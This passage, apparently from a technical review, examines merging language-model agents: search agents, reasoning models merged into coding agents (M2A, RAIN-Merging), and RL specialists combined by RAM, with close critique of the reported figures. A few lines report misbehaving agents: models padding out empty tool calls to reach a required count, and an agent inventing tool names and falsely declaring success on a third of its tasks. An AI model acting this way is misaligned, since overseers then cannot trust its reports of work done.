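More searching alone doesn't fix the problem. When Wang and colleagues computed OBM's saliency scores from samples of the benchmarks themselves, the resulting model's use of image search across MMSearch and LiveVQA rose from 20.4% to 28.0% of questions, but its accuracy fell from 12.4% to 11.4%.

Separate evidence also suggests that a model's decision to call a tool is simple and easy to trigger. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a single direction in the internal activations of Qwen3-8B that controls this decision. Adding the direction changes the model's activations as it runs, not its weights. The researchers found the direction using coding tasks, then tested it on web retrieval, database queries and sending email, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. Adding it made the model start a tool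 call on every prompt where it otherwise would not have, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. If such a small change can start a tool call, a higher search rate after a merge is weak evidence that the harder parts of the skill also transferred.

Qwen-VL already used tools before merging. With only a prompt, it ran text searches on 45% of MMSearch questions. The experiment is better described as making a model that already used tools use them more readily.

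### Merged models as starting points for training

Wang and colleagues also ran RL on the merged models, using the same 5,000 training examples and settings for each. The benefit of merging is clearer here. A model that rarely searches produces few successful searches for RL to reinforce, so training starts slowly. After 5 steps, the OBM merge had exceeded the training accuracy that the other models reached after 9 steps, a full pass through the data.

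The differences were smaller by the end of training. The table averages the five checkpoints that Wang and colleagues report from steps 44 to 52.

| Starting point for RL | FVQA-test | InfoSeek | MMSearch | LiveVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 28.6 | 34.1 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 25.5 |
| Task arithmetic merge | 29.1 | 34.5 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 26.9 |
| TIES merge | 30.2 | 35.2 | 23.7 | 15.8 | 26.2 |
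| OBM merge | 29.0 | 34.7 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 26.8 |

The task arithmetic merge led the prompted Qwen-VL by an average of 3.9 points before RL and 1.4 points after. Most of the remaining lead came from MMSearch. In the paper's headline comparison of each model's best checkpoint, OBM scored 27.6% and Qwen-VL scored 26.0%. OBM's checkpoint answered 53 MMSearch questions correctly and Qwen-VL's answered 42, but their averages on the other three sets were within a tenth of a point of each other. OBM's MMSearch score also varied by as much as 10 questions between checkpoints, so choosing the best one overstates its performance.

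Wang and colleagues say that merging raises the best performance the agent can eventually reach. Their data are stronger evidence that merging gives the agent a head start, because the model that began as plain Qwen-VL was still improving slowly near the end of training, and they did not train it longer to see whether it would catch up. They also report no repeated runs.

Somewhat surprisingly, the TIES merge was worse than direct answering on three of the four sets before training, but it finished training ahead of plain Qwen-VL and had the best scores of all on FVQA-test and InfoSeek, the two sets closest to the training data. A merge that scores poorly at first can evidently still be worth training. Lin and colleagues had seen the same in mathematics, where a merge that had lost most of its ability recovered with fine-tuning. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models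 for Better Instruction Following* (2026) reports a similar advantage in medicine, where merges of a clinical model with a general instruction-following model led both before and after fine-tuning. In *ORBIT* (2026), averaging models with different reasoning budgets gave a better starting point for distillation than the last model from a sequence of RL stages.

### Specialists that really can't call tools

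A theorem prover provides a stricter test. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a 32-billion-parameter model made by training Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* that this training had almost eliminated the model's ability to call tools. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on BFCL, while the prover scored close to zero.

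They tried to restore tool calling by merging the prover with Qwen3-32B using SLERP, varying the mix in steps of 10% from one model to the other. As the share of Qwen3-32B increased, tool calls returned but the model got worse at proving theorems, and no mixture was good at both.

It would have been surprising if the merge had added a new skill. The prover descends from Qwen3-32B, so moving it back towards Qwen3-32B is nearly the same as multiplying its task vector by a number below 1. This undoes some of the prover's training and adds no skill that the model lacked before that training. A better test would be to train a copy of Qwen3-32B to use tools more, then add that copy's task vector to the prover, which Chung and colleagues did not do.

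A small amount of training did work. The researchers fine-tuned the prover on 100 carefully chosen sessions in which a model searched a library of Lean theorems and used what it found in a proof. Its score on part of BFCL rose from 4.6% to 83.8%, although none of the sessions involved the kind of general-purpose tools that BFCL tests. With 32 attempts per problem, the prover solved 48 of the 186 problems in ProofNet, up from 40, but its score on the easier miniF2F benchmark fell from 84.0% to 82.0%. The prover must have retained the ability to call tools, since 100 examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. So a merge that seems to give a specialised model tool use may only be uncovering an ability that specialisation had hidden.

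In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by starting from base models. They used SFT to train five specialists from each base, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, and then merged all five. With Qwen3-4B, the tool specialist scored 66.0% on BFCL. The other four scored 29.7% or 29.8%, perhaps because a model that never calls a tool still gets credit on questions where making no call is correct. The task arithmetic merge scored 31.1%, so it kept almost none of the tool specialist's advantage, although it kept over 90% of the specialists' accuracy on competition mathematics. At 8 billion parameters, the tool specialist scored 67.5%, task arithmetic 31.5%, and the best merge without further training 39.1%.

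This is much worse than the result with Search-R1. Merging five donors instead of two could be part of the reason, but Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with two in *BACAM*. They merged two agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for online shopping and one for using tools over several turns. The tool agent completed 30% of the multi-turn BFCL tasks, and the original Qwen model completed 7%. None of the models made with ordinary merging methods completed more than 2%, so they were worse at using tools than the original Qwen model.

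The search skill transferred much better than multi-turn tool use in the same experiments. Li and colleagues merged four agents, including one trained to search for answers to multi-step questions. The model merged by task arithmetic scored 20.8% on those questions, compared with 24.3% for the search agent and 12.5% for the original model. The merged model scored 2% on the multi-turn tool tasks.

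The difference may lie in what the two tasks demand. A search agent has one tool, which takes a few words of plain text, and a slightly worse query often returns much the same pages. The BFCL tasks involve many tools with exact names and parameters, and an error in an early call can spoil all the later ones. *AgentPatch* (Shao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from merged agents that operate a phone. The specialist agent and the merged model both found the right file, but the specialist long-pressed it and the merged model tapped it. The tap opened a menu that the merged model never got out of.

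The format of the tool call can also matter. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a tool specialist whose call format used new special tokens. It scored 46.4% on tool use when its input and output layers were trained along with the rest, and 20.3% when those layers were frozen. The model without tool training scored 19.6%. Merges that leave those layers out, as Huang and colleagues did with Breeze, could have the same problem. Search-R1 writes its searches between ordinary text tags, which may have made its skill unusually easy to transfer.

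Still, Li and colleagues' experiments produced a mixture of the parents' weights that can use tools over many turns. Their method chooses a separate coefficient between 0 and 1 for every weight. The merged model completed 38% of the multi-turn tool tasks, more than the tool agent it came from. To find the coefficients, they had each candidate model attempt tasks, compared its choices with the specialist's, and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent, using eight graphics cards. This is essentially training, even though every weight in the finished model lies between the values in existing models.

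## What happens when a reasoning model is merged into an agent?

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, mostly on mathematics and programming problems that a model can solve in one reply. An agent also needs to reason, but it has to stop, act, and read the result. Chen, Cao and colleagues attribute the split between models good at reasoning and models good at using tools to their different training objectives in *A²FM*. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that agents that reason for too long start to assume things about their environment instead of checking them. Merging looks like a way to get both skills with little compute, but a reasoning model's task vector may also carry the tendency to finish everything in one reply.

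### Longer reasoning, fewer steps

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that merged Search-R1, tested this in *M2A* with two descendants of Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained the agent, Agent-8B, by SFT on 30,000 coding sessions. The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a public release from DeepSeek. The main test was SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. The model worked on each issue through OpenHands, a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files, and it succeeded if its final patch passed the official tests. Scores are averaged over three runs.

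| | Issues resolved, % | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.0 | 253 | 175 |
| Reasoning model alone | 0.2 | 1,801 | 9 |
| Joint SFT on both kinds of data | 41.1 | 347 | 150 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 47.6 | 837 | 87 |
| Merged by SLERP | 47.2 | 747 | 88 |
| Merged by TIES | 39.0 | 495 | 112 |
| Merged by DARE | 22.0 | 1,219 | 69 |
| Merged by M2A | 51.2 | 327 | 178 |

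The reasoning model resolved about one issue in 500. Adding some of its task vector to the agent halved the number of steps and more than tripled the reasoning at each step. Wang and colleagues describe this as damage to the agent's behaviour. That description fits the TIES and DARE merges, but the task arithmetic merge resolved 3.6 percentage points more issues than the agent alone, so some of the agent's 175 steps were probably wasted. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how well an agent acts. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gemini and Grok models asked to make 50 or more tool calls often made empty ones until they reached that number.

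A more serious problem is that plain merging is very sensitive to the merge coefficient. Wang and colleagues tried a range of coefficients for each standard method and reported the best one. Below that value, the merged model's reasoning was about as short as the agent's. Somewhat above it, the reasoning suddenly grew almost to the maximum response length, and the score collapsed.

The task arithmetic result also seems to say something about adding agentic skill to a model that lacks it. The formula they used was

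θ_merged = θ_agent + α τ_reason

Since θ_agent is θ_base + τ_agent, this is the same as

θ_merged = (θ_base + α τ_reason) + τ_agent

So one can also describe the merge as adding the full agent vector, τ_agent, to a reasoning model whose own vector is scaled by α. At α = 1, that model would be the original reasoning model, which resolves almost nothing alone, and a score of 47.6% would mean that adding τ_agent had turned it into a capable agent. But Wang and colleagues tuned α. If the best value was small, they added τ_agent to something close to the base model, and adding it to the base model itself just gives Agent-8B. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can gain from a reasoning vector, but much weaker evidence that a reasoning model can become an agent.

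### Protecting the switch from thinking to acting

M2A tries to add the reasoning without changing how the agent decides when to think and when to act. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent on about 300 coding tasks from a separate dataset and take 100 individual steps from the recorded sessions.
2. Find the special tokens that open or close a block of thinking or a tool call. At each layer, collect the activations (the lists of numbers that enter the layer) at these tokens and at five neighbouring tokens inside the block.
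3. Find the subspace that these activations span, meaning every list of numbers that one can make by scaling and adding them.
4. Remove from the reasoning vector every component that acts on this subspace.
5. Set the merge coefficient for each layer to β × (size of the agent's update) / (size of the reasoning update), where β is one number for the whole model.
6. Leave out layers where the two updates point in less similar directions than average.

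Removing components in this way is called null-space projection. Let W be one of the agent's weight matrices and h an activation that enters it, so the output is Wh. Adding an update D to W changes the output by Dh. The projection alters D to make Dh zero for every protected h.

Choose perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the protected subspace, and make them the columns of a matrix Q. Then QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Now define

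P_null = I − QQᵀ

Any protected activation is a combination of the columns of Q, so h = Qa for some list of numbers a. Therefore

P_null h = Qa − Q(QᵀQ)a = Qa − Qa = 0

and, if one adds D P_null to the agent instead of D,

(W + D P_null)h = Wh + D(P_null h) = Wh.

For example, a single unit might have two inputs, a protected activation of (3, 4), and a reasoning update that adds 2 to the first weight and 1 to the second. Without projection, the update raises the unit's output for the protected activation by 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The protected direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8), and the update's component along it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which changes the output for (3, 4) by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. For the perpendicular input (4, −3), both the original and the projected update add 5. Most inputs lie somewhere between the protected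 and perpendicular directions. For (1, 0), projection reduces the increase from 2 to 0.8.

This proof covers only one matrix with a fixed input. The projected update still changes activations at other tokens, and attention carries those changes forward to the tokens where the agent decides to act. The activations there will therefore no longer exactly match the ones M2A recorded.

The calculation in the experiments was also approximate. Each recorded step has up to four markers with six activations each, so 100 steps give up to 2,400 activations, and most of the matrices in Qwen3-8B take 4,096 inputs. 300 steps give up to 7,200 activations, which could span the whole input space. If they did, an exact projection would delete nearly all of the reasoning update. Wang and colleagues instead enforced a sample of the constraints slightly loosely, and with 300 steps the merged model still scored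 50.8%. So the derivation explains what M2A aims for but doesn't guarantee that the merged agent keeps its behaviour.

### How much M2A improved the agent

The M2A merge resolved about 36 more of the 500 issues than the agent alone, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. It took about as many steps, with 29% more reasoning at each. It also searched more before its first edit (25.3 searches instead of 19.5) and made fewer edits overall (16.7 instead of 20.1). In one example, the fix was to pass an extra setting to a scikit-learn function. The agent alone replaced an existing setting with the new one, while the merged model kept both. Calibrating and merging took about 16 GPU-hours, compared with about 960 for training the agent.

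Null-space projection was the most important part of the method. Without it, the merge improved only slightly on the agent alone.

The scores varied by less than a point between runs, but the choice of layers mattered more than that suggests.

| Layers merged | Issues resolved, % |
|---|---|
| 18–22 | 46.2 |
| 17–23 | 50.0 |
| 16–25 | 45.6 |
| 15–25 | 49.6 |
| 14–28 | 51.2 |

The score goes up and down by about four points from one range to the next, less smoothly than one would expect when each range contains the one above it. Adding just layer 15 to the range raises the score from 45.6% to 49.6%. Wang and colleagues compared the ranges on the same 500 issues they used for the main result, so the 7.2-point gain probably includes some luck. Still, even the worst range did better than the agent alone.

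The comparison with joint SFT is less clear. A model trained on coding sessions and mathematics together scored 41.1%, and training for fewer or more passes through the data didn't help. But that model learned mathematics from 30,000 examples in another developer's dataset, whereas the merges used DeepSeek's finished reasoning model. The difference could therefore come partly from better reasoning data and partly from the method of combining the skills.

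### Other models, scaffolds and tasks

Wang and colleagues repeated the coding test with Llama-3.1-8B and with two other scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and R2E. They also ran tests on GAIA, whose questions for general-purpose assistants often require several tools.

| Score, % | Agent alone | Task arithmetic | SLERP | TIES | DARE | M2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHands | 17.6 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 23.0 |
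| Qwen3-8B, mini-SWE-agent | 42.6 | 43.5 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, R2E | 46.6 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 34.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 73.3 | 66.1 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 78.8 |

M2A had the highest score in every row, although its lead over SLERP with Llama was only 1.2 points. The GAIA scores are consistent with a single run of 165 questions, in which M2A got nine more right than the agent alone and task arithmetic got twelve fewer. Differences of that size could be partly chance, but SLERP's drop from 121 right answers to 44 is too large to be explained that way.

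On GAIA, the task arithmetic merge again used about three times as many reasoning tokens per step (2,759 instead of 850), but the number of steps fell only from 13.7 to 11.0. M2A took 19.2 steps and used 959 tokens per step.

Whether a plain merge such as SLERP helps can depend on the scaffold. With Qwen3-8B, the SLERP merge scored 3.2 points above the agent alone in OpenHands but 8.8 points below it in mini-SWE-agent, on the same 500 issues. An evaluator who tested only one scaffold could easily misjudge the merge.

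### RAIN-Merging: starting from the reasoning model

M2A adapts its projection from *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which merged in the other direction. *RAIN-Merging* started with a reasoning model and added the task vector of an instruction-tuned model, because reasoning models often solve a problem but ignore instructions about how to present the answer.

RAIN-Merging protects only the tokens that open and close the model's thinking, which are easy to damage. In the 7-billion-parameter test, 6.4% of the outputs from a plain task arithmetic merge never closed the thinking block, so the reasoning ran into the answer. With RAIN-Merging's projection, none did. The plain merge failed in this way even though the main directions of the two task vectors were nearly perpendicular throughout the model. Huang and colleagues prove for these tokens that right angles between task vectors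 don't guarantee unchanged outputs. For the same reason, such angles are a poor check for interference in general.

RAIN-Merging then sets a separate strength for each attention head. The strength is higher if the head attends to the instructions while the model writes the parts of the answer they govern, and lower if it attends to them while the model writes other parts.

The merge raised the reasoning model's IFEval score from 55.5% to 63.2% and its average mathematics score from 64.8% to 68.8%. The IFEval gain is suspect because Huang and colleagues chose the merging strengths using 365 examples they built from IFEval itself. Scores on the other three instruction-following tests rose by two to three points. Scores on two agent tasks also rose slightly, from 22.0 to 25.0 on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and from 26.6 to 29.4 on WebShop, a simulated online store.

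When Wang and colleagues used RAIN-Merging to add reasoning to Agent-8B, almost nothing changed. The merged model resolved 43.2% of the issues, with 263 reasoning tokens per step and 170 steps. They conclude that protecting the thinking format isn't enough for an agent. But they tuned the coefficients of the other standard methods, while for RAIN-Merging they kept its own rule for setting strengths, which favours heads that attend to instructions. The strengths may have been too low to add much reasoning.

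### Do reasoning and tool use compete?

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, argue that the two skills interfere even when a model learns them together. They studied training rather than merging, mostly with agents that answer questions by searching. Using the same base model and data, they trained one version only on the tokens in its reasoning, another only on the tokens in its tool calls, and a third on both. They then sampled 50 answers to each question from every version and estimated an interaction between the two skills. In terms of log-odds, L = log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the chance of a right answer, it works out to

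interaction = L_both − L_reasoning − L_tools + L_base

The interaction was negative for most questions, which means that joint training achieved less than the two separate gains added together.

The interaction can be negative even if neither skill damaged the other. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, either kind of training alone raises this to 80%, and joint training raises it to 90%. The interaction is about −2.0, even though the jointly trained model is the best of the four. The two kinds of training may just be helping with the same questions. Li and colleagues found that negative values were concentrated among questions that a model with either skill alone could solve, which fits this explanation.

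They also found that the gradients for reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens were nearly perpendicular, and they treat this as the cause of the conflict. But to a first approximation, a small step along the sum of two perpendicular gradients improves both skills. If the gradients are equally large and the step has a fixed length, each skill improves about 71% as much as it would from a step along its own gradient.

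The better evidence for a conflict comes from their remedy, DART, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains two LoRA adapters, one active while the model reasons and the other while it writes a tool call. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose from 33.6% for ordinary joint training to 39.9%. A single adapter with the same total rank did no better than joint training, so the gain came from separating the skills rather than from extra parameters. The gain was smaller in larger models, at 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, on fewer tests, 1.7 points for Qwen3-14B-Base. If this pattern holds, competition between the two skills may matter less in models larger than those in most merging experiments.

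Reasoning may also help a model use tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes adding software tools to two agents that normally operate a computer through its screen. The agents differed only in their underlying model. The tools raised the score of the agent built on a reasoning model and lowered the score of the one built on a non-reasoning model. The non-reasoning agent invented tool names. It also wrongly declared success on 33.0% of the 309 tasks, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning agent.

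## Can separately trained RL agents be merged into one?

Besides any competition between the skills, training one model on several agent tasks at once is a practical problem because all the environments have to run during training. In RL, the model learns from its own latest attempts, so a developer who wants one agent that browses websites, plays games and uses a terminal must run all three environments together, each with its own way of scoring attempts. Training a separate specialist in each environment and then merging them avoids the need to run the environments together.

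### An industrial example

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance, 2025) describes an agent built by merging separately trained RL agents. UI-TARS-2 operates computers and phones mainly through their screens. Its training environments ran on several thousand virtual machines with Windows, Ubuntu or Android, and on a separate system of browsers for games. The researchers judged that joint RL across all these environments would be unstable and require far too much computation, because the tasks differ in length, in the actions available, and in how hard each attempt is to run.

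They therefore started several RL runs from one checkpoint that had already been through SFT. One run covered finding information through a browser, another general website tasks, another games, and others tasks that also allow terminal commands and outside tools. The merged model is a weighted average of the n specialists:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ

The weights α are non-negative and sum to 1. The researchers justify averaging by citing the linear mode connectivity of models with the same starting point. UI-TARS-2 has 230 billion parameters, over three times as many as the largest Llama models that Cao and colleagues merged, and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

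According to ByteDance, the merged model kept each specialist's performance and, on tasks that need several skills, does almost as well as the best specialist in each. But the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* doesn't list the specialists' scores alongside the merged model's or give the values of α. The shared checkpoint was already a good agent before any RL, so even a merge that lost everything the specialists had learned from RL would have produced a working agent. The checkpoint scored 43.0% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks, and averaged 44% of human performance on 15 games, compared with 47.5% and 60% for the finished UI-TARS-2.

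ByteDance also tried joint training on a smaller problem, searching for information either through the screen alone or with extra tools. The jointly trained model saw half as much data for each method as a model trained on only one, yet it did better on screen-only tasks than the model trained only on those. The researchers conclude that merging is more efficient, while joint training transfers more between skills. They didn't include a merged model in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of joint training's benefit a merge would lose.

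### How many weights does RL change?

Whether averaging damages RL-trained agents depends partly on how many weights their training changed. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL, counting DPO as RL. They treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In the main comparison, 68.5% to 96.0% of each model's weights were unchanged, although an appendix lists one model at 53%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by RL directly from its base model, still had 86% unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they checked.

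The weights that RL leaves unchanged seem to matter little. When the researchers repeated an RL run in mathematics with those weights frozen, the model scored 72.2% on a test of 500 problems, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that this sparsity comes mainly from training on text that the model was already likely to produce, so RL itself may not be the cause. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's usual output left only about 7% unchanged. An agent trained by SFT on a stronger model's sessions could therefore have a much denser task vector than one trained by RL on its own attempts.

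Rounding may also explain part of it. The models in the study store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, representable values are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight by less than half of that, the saved value stays the same. The researchers' own runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005. Common optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so it could take more than a hundred steps in one direction to change the saved value.

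The researchers tested how much their cutoff for counting a weight as unchanged mattered by making it a thousand times smaller. The share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in one model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in another. This test doesn't rule out rounding as a cause of the unchanged weights, because the rounding happened before the comparison.

### Keeping one agent's changes whole

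In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that this sparsity makes ordinary merging work poorly for RL agents. They used three public agents that other groups had trained by RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: CURE, which writes code and unit tests; ToolRL, which calls tools; and MemAgent, which answers questions about very long texts.

| Agent | Share of all weights changed | Share of its changes that no other agent made |
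|---|---|---|
| Coding (CURE) | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Tool use (ToolRL) | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| Memory (MemAgent) | 54.3% | 47.5% |

If only one of three agents changed a weight, averaging the models divides that change by three, even though the other two agents made no competing change. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test it, they took the changes unique to one agent and added only those to the original Qwen model. They report that this clearly improved the model at that agent's skill and hardly affected its other skills, and that dividing the same changes by three lost much of the improvement.

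Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats each weight according to how many agents changed it by more than 0.00001:

- if no agent changed it, keep the base value,
- if only agent t changed it, add λₜ times that agent's change,
- if two or more agents changed it, add the average of those agents' changes.

Plain RAM sets λₜ to 1. A variant, RAM+, makes it slightly larger to compensate for what the agent loses where its changes are averaged with others. Let ρₜ be the number of agent t's changes that it shares with another agent, divided by the number that it doesn't share. Then

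λₜ = 1 + 0.1 × min(ρₜ, 2).

The formula comes from assuming that every changed weight contributes equally to the skill, and that averaging removes a fixed fraction of the shared changes' effect. In the example below, the tool agent has one unshared change and two shared ones, so ρ = 2 and λ = 1.2.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's change | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tool agent's change | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
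| Memory agent's change | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average of all three | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RAM | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| RAM+ | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Sum (task arithmetic, λ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

RAM keeps the tool agent's whole change to weight 1 but doesn't resolve the conflict at weight 3, where the merged weight rises even though the tool agent's training lowered it. With λ = 1, task arithmetic dilutes nothing, so it also keeps the whole change to weight 1, but it makes a larger total change to weight 2 (last row). Yuan and colleagues argue that in practice λ has to be small to stop shared changes from growing too large. They searched values from 0.1 to 1 for task arithmetic but don't report which one they used.

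Dilution also can't fully explain what happens to the coding agent. About 94% of the weights changed in the coding agent also changed in another agent, which is more than chance would predict given how many weights the others changed. RAM therefore keeps the coding agent's changes at full size in only about 0.2% of the model's weights and averages the rest with the other agents' changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance would predict. Two of their runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changes, compared with 37% expected by chance.

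### What the merge kept

The table below averages four scores in each area. The coding scores measure whether the model's programs and unit tests are correct, the tool scores come from four parts of BFCL, and the memory scores come from questions about texts of 7,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Average score, % | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
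| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Tool agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| Merged by TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Merged by DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| Merged by RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Merged by RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.6 |

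The tool column is the best evidence for dilution. Task arithmetic kept only about a third of the tool agent's gain over the original Qwen model, while RAM kept all of it. In coding, all five merges in the table scored higher than the coding agent, including the ones that supposedly dilute its changes. Two others that Yuan and colleagues tried, Fisher merging (40.6%) and DARE with TIES (37.6%), scored lower than the coding agent. Coding was probably easy to preserve here because the memory agent was already as good at it as the coding agent.

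DARE helped task arithmetic surprisingly much, given that its dropping and rescaling leave the expected update the same. The two merges may have used different coefficients, but rounding is another possible explanation. If one agent's training raised a weight by a single bfloat16 step, averaging three models reduces that change to a third of a step, which rounds to zero when the merged model is saved in bfloat16. If DARE drops 90% of changes, it scales each remaining one-step change up to ten steps, so the averaged change is about three steps and isn't rounded away. DARE would then preserve some changes that plain averaging erases, and RAM would preserve all the unshared ones. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but comparing merges saved at higher precision would be an easy way to do so.

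### Did the merged model beat the specialists?

Yuan and colleagues claim that the merged model outperforms the specialists on the tasks they were trained for. The right-hand column of the table can't show this, because each specialist's average includes two tasks it wasn't trained for. Using each of the three specialists on its own task would give an average of 64.4%. RAM scored about the same, and RAM+ scored two points higher.

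Some of that lead comes from very few questions. On the part of BFCL that requires several different calls at once for a real user's request, RAM+ scored 70.83% and the tool agent 58.33%. All scores on this part are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it has 24 questions, so RAM+ would have got 17 right and the tool agent 14. An appendix lists RAM+ at 66.67% on the same part, which would be 16 right. On the longest memory test in the table, RAM+ led the memory agent by 82.0% to 77.3%, which fits a difference of six questions out of 128.

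The choice of settings could also have helped RAM+. Yuan and colleagues used these 12 scores to compare five strengths of the RAM+ adjustment, including zero. The averages ranged from 64.8% to 66.6%, and the headline result is the highest of the five.

Their appendix covers many more tests, and there the specialists come out ahead in all three areas.

| Average score, % | Specialist | RAM | RAM+ |
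|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (16 scores) | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Tool use (13 scores) | 77.7 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Memory (13 scores) | 78.4 | 76.1 | 77.6 |

The merged model RAM produces scores within about two points of each of its three parents on the tasks that parent was trained for, but it doesn't beat them. That is a good result for a merge that took 75 seconds and needed no data.

The tool agent's judgement about when to call a tool transferred less well than its ability to write calls. On real users' requests where no available tool was relevant, the tool agent made no call 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the original Qwen model. The RAM and RAM+ merges lost this improvement, both scoring about 68%. The memory agent scored only 56.1%, and averaging in its weight changes may have caused the loss.

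Yuan and colleagues got broadly similar results when they merged mathematics, search and tool-use agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though merging damaged this smaller model more easily. On IFEval's strict scoring of individual instructions, the RAM merge scored 1.9 points below the original Llama model, and the two DARE merges scored more than 9 points below it.

The BFCL tests that Yuan and colleagues used all consist of single-turn calls. In *BACAM*, ordinary merges of agents from the same Qwen model completed at most 2% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Yuan and colleagues' results are good evidence that RAM can preserve the ability to format several calls at once, but they don't show that it can preserve the ability to complete multi-turn tasks.

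### Merging compared with joint training

Measuring how much performance merging loses requires a joint model trained on the same tasks, which Yuan and colleagues did not have. McClendon trained one for AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday digital tasks across several simulated apps and hidden checks determine whether it succeeded. AppWorld is much more demanding than a test of single calls because each task can take many rounds of interaction.

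AppWorld labels its tasks by difficulty. McClendon used RL to train one Qwen3-8B specialist on the easy tasks, another on the medium ones, and a joint model on both. He then merged the specialists with TIES and with RAM+ and tested every model on 168 new tasks. The table converts his percentages for each difficulty into numbers of tasks. The last column gives partial credit, the average share of a task's checks that the model passed.

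| | Easy (57) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) | All tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before RL | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 (6.6%) | – |
| Easy-task specialist | 18 | 2 | 1 | 21 (12.5%) | 37.9% |
| Medium-task specialist | 17 | 5 | 1 | 23 (13.7%) | 52.3% |
| Joint RL | 21 | 5 | 1 | 27 (16.1%) | 53.9% |
| Merged by TIES | 20 | 4 | 0 | 24 (14.3%) | 44.6% |
| Merged by RAM+ | 21 | 5 | 0 | 26 (15.5%) | 45.9% |

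Joint RL completed one more task than the RAM+ merge. McClendon concludes that merging matches joint training on this measure, but adds that he has not proved the two equal. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the merge failed, the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed, and both completed only 13 of the same tasks. For the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the 27 tasks on which they differed would have to split at least 20 to 7. That would be a gap of almost eight percentage points in overall completion rate, not much less than joint RL's whole gain over the original model. A real advantage of four or five points for joint training could easily have gone undetected.

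The experiment is also a weak test of combining different skills. The two specialists completed almost the same number of easy tasks, and the difference between their totals could be due to chance. The merges didn't do significantly better than the medium-task specialist either. A coding agent and a phone agent have much less in common, and merging them could reduce performance much more.

Merging didn't save any training here. The specialists reached their best training reward after five rounds each and the joint model after nine, so the total was about the same. Merging would save training when the environments are hard to run together, or when different groups own them.

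### Why the merging method made so little difference

TIES and RAM+ finished only two tasks apart. McClendon explains this with the cosine between the specialists' task vectors, which measures how far they point the same way:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

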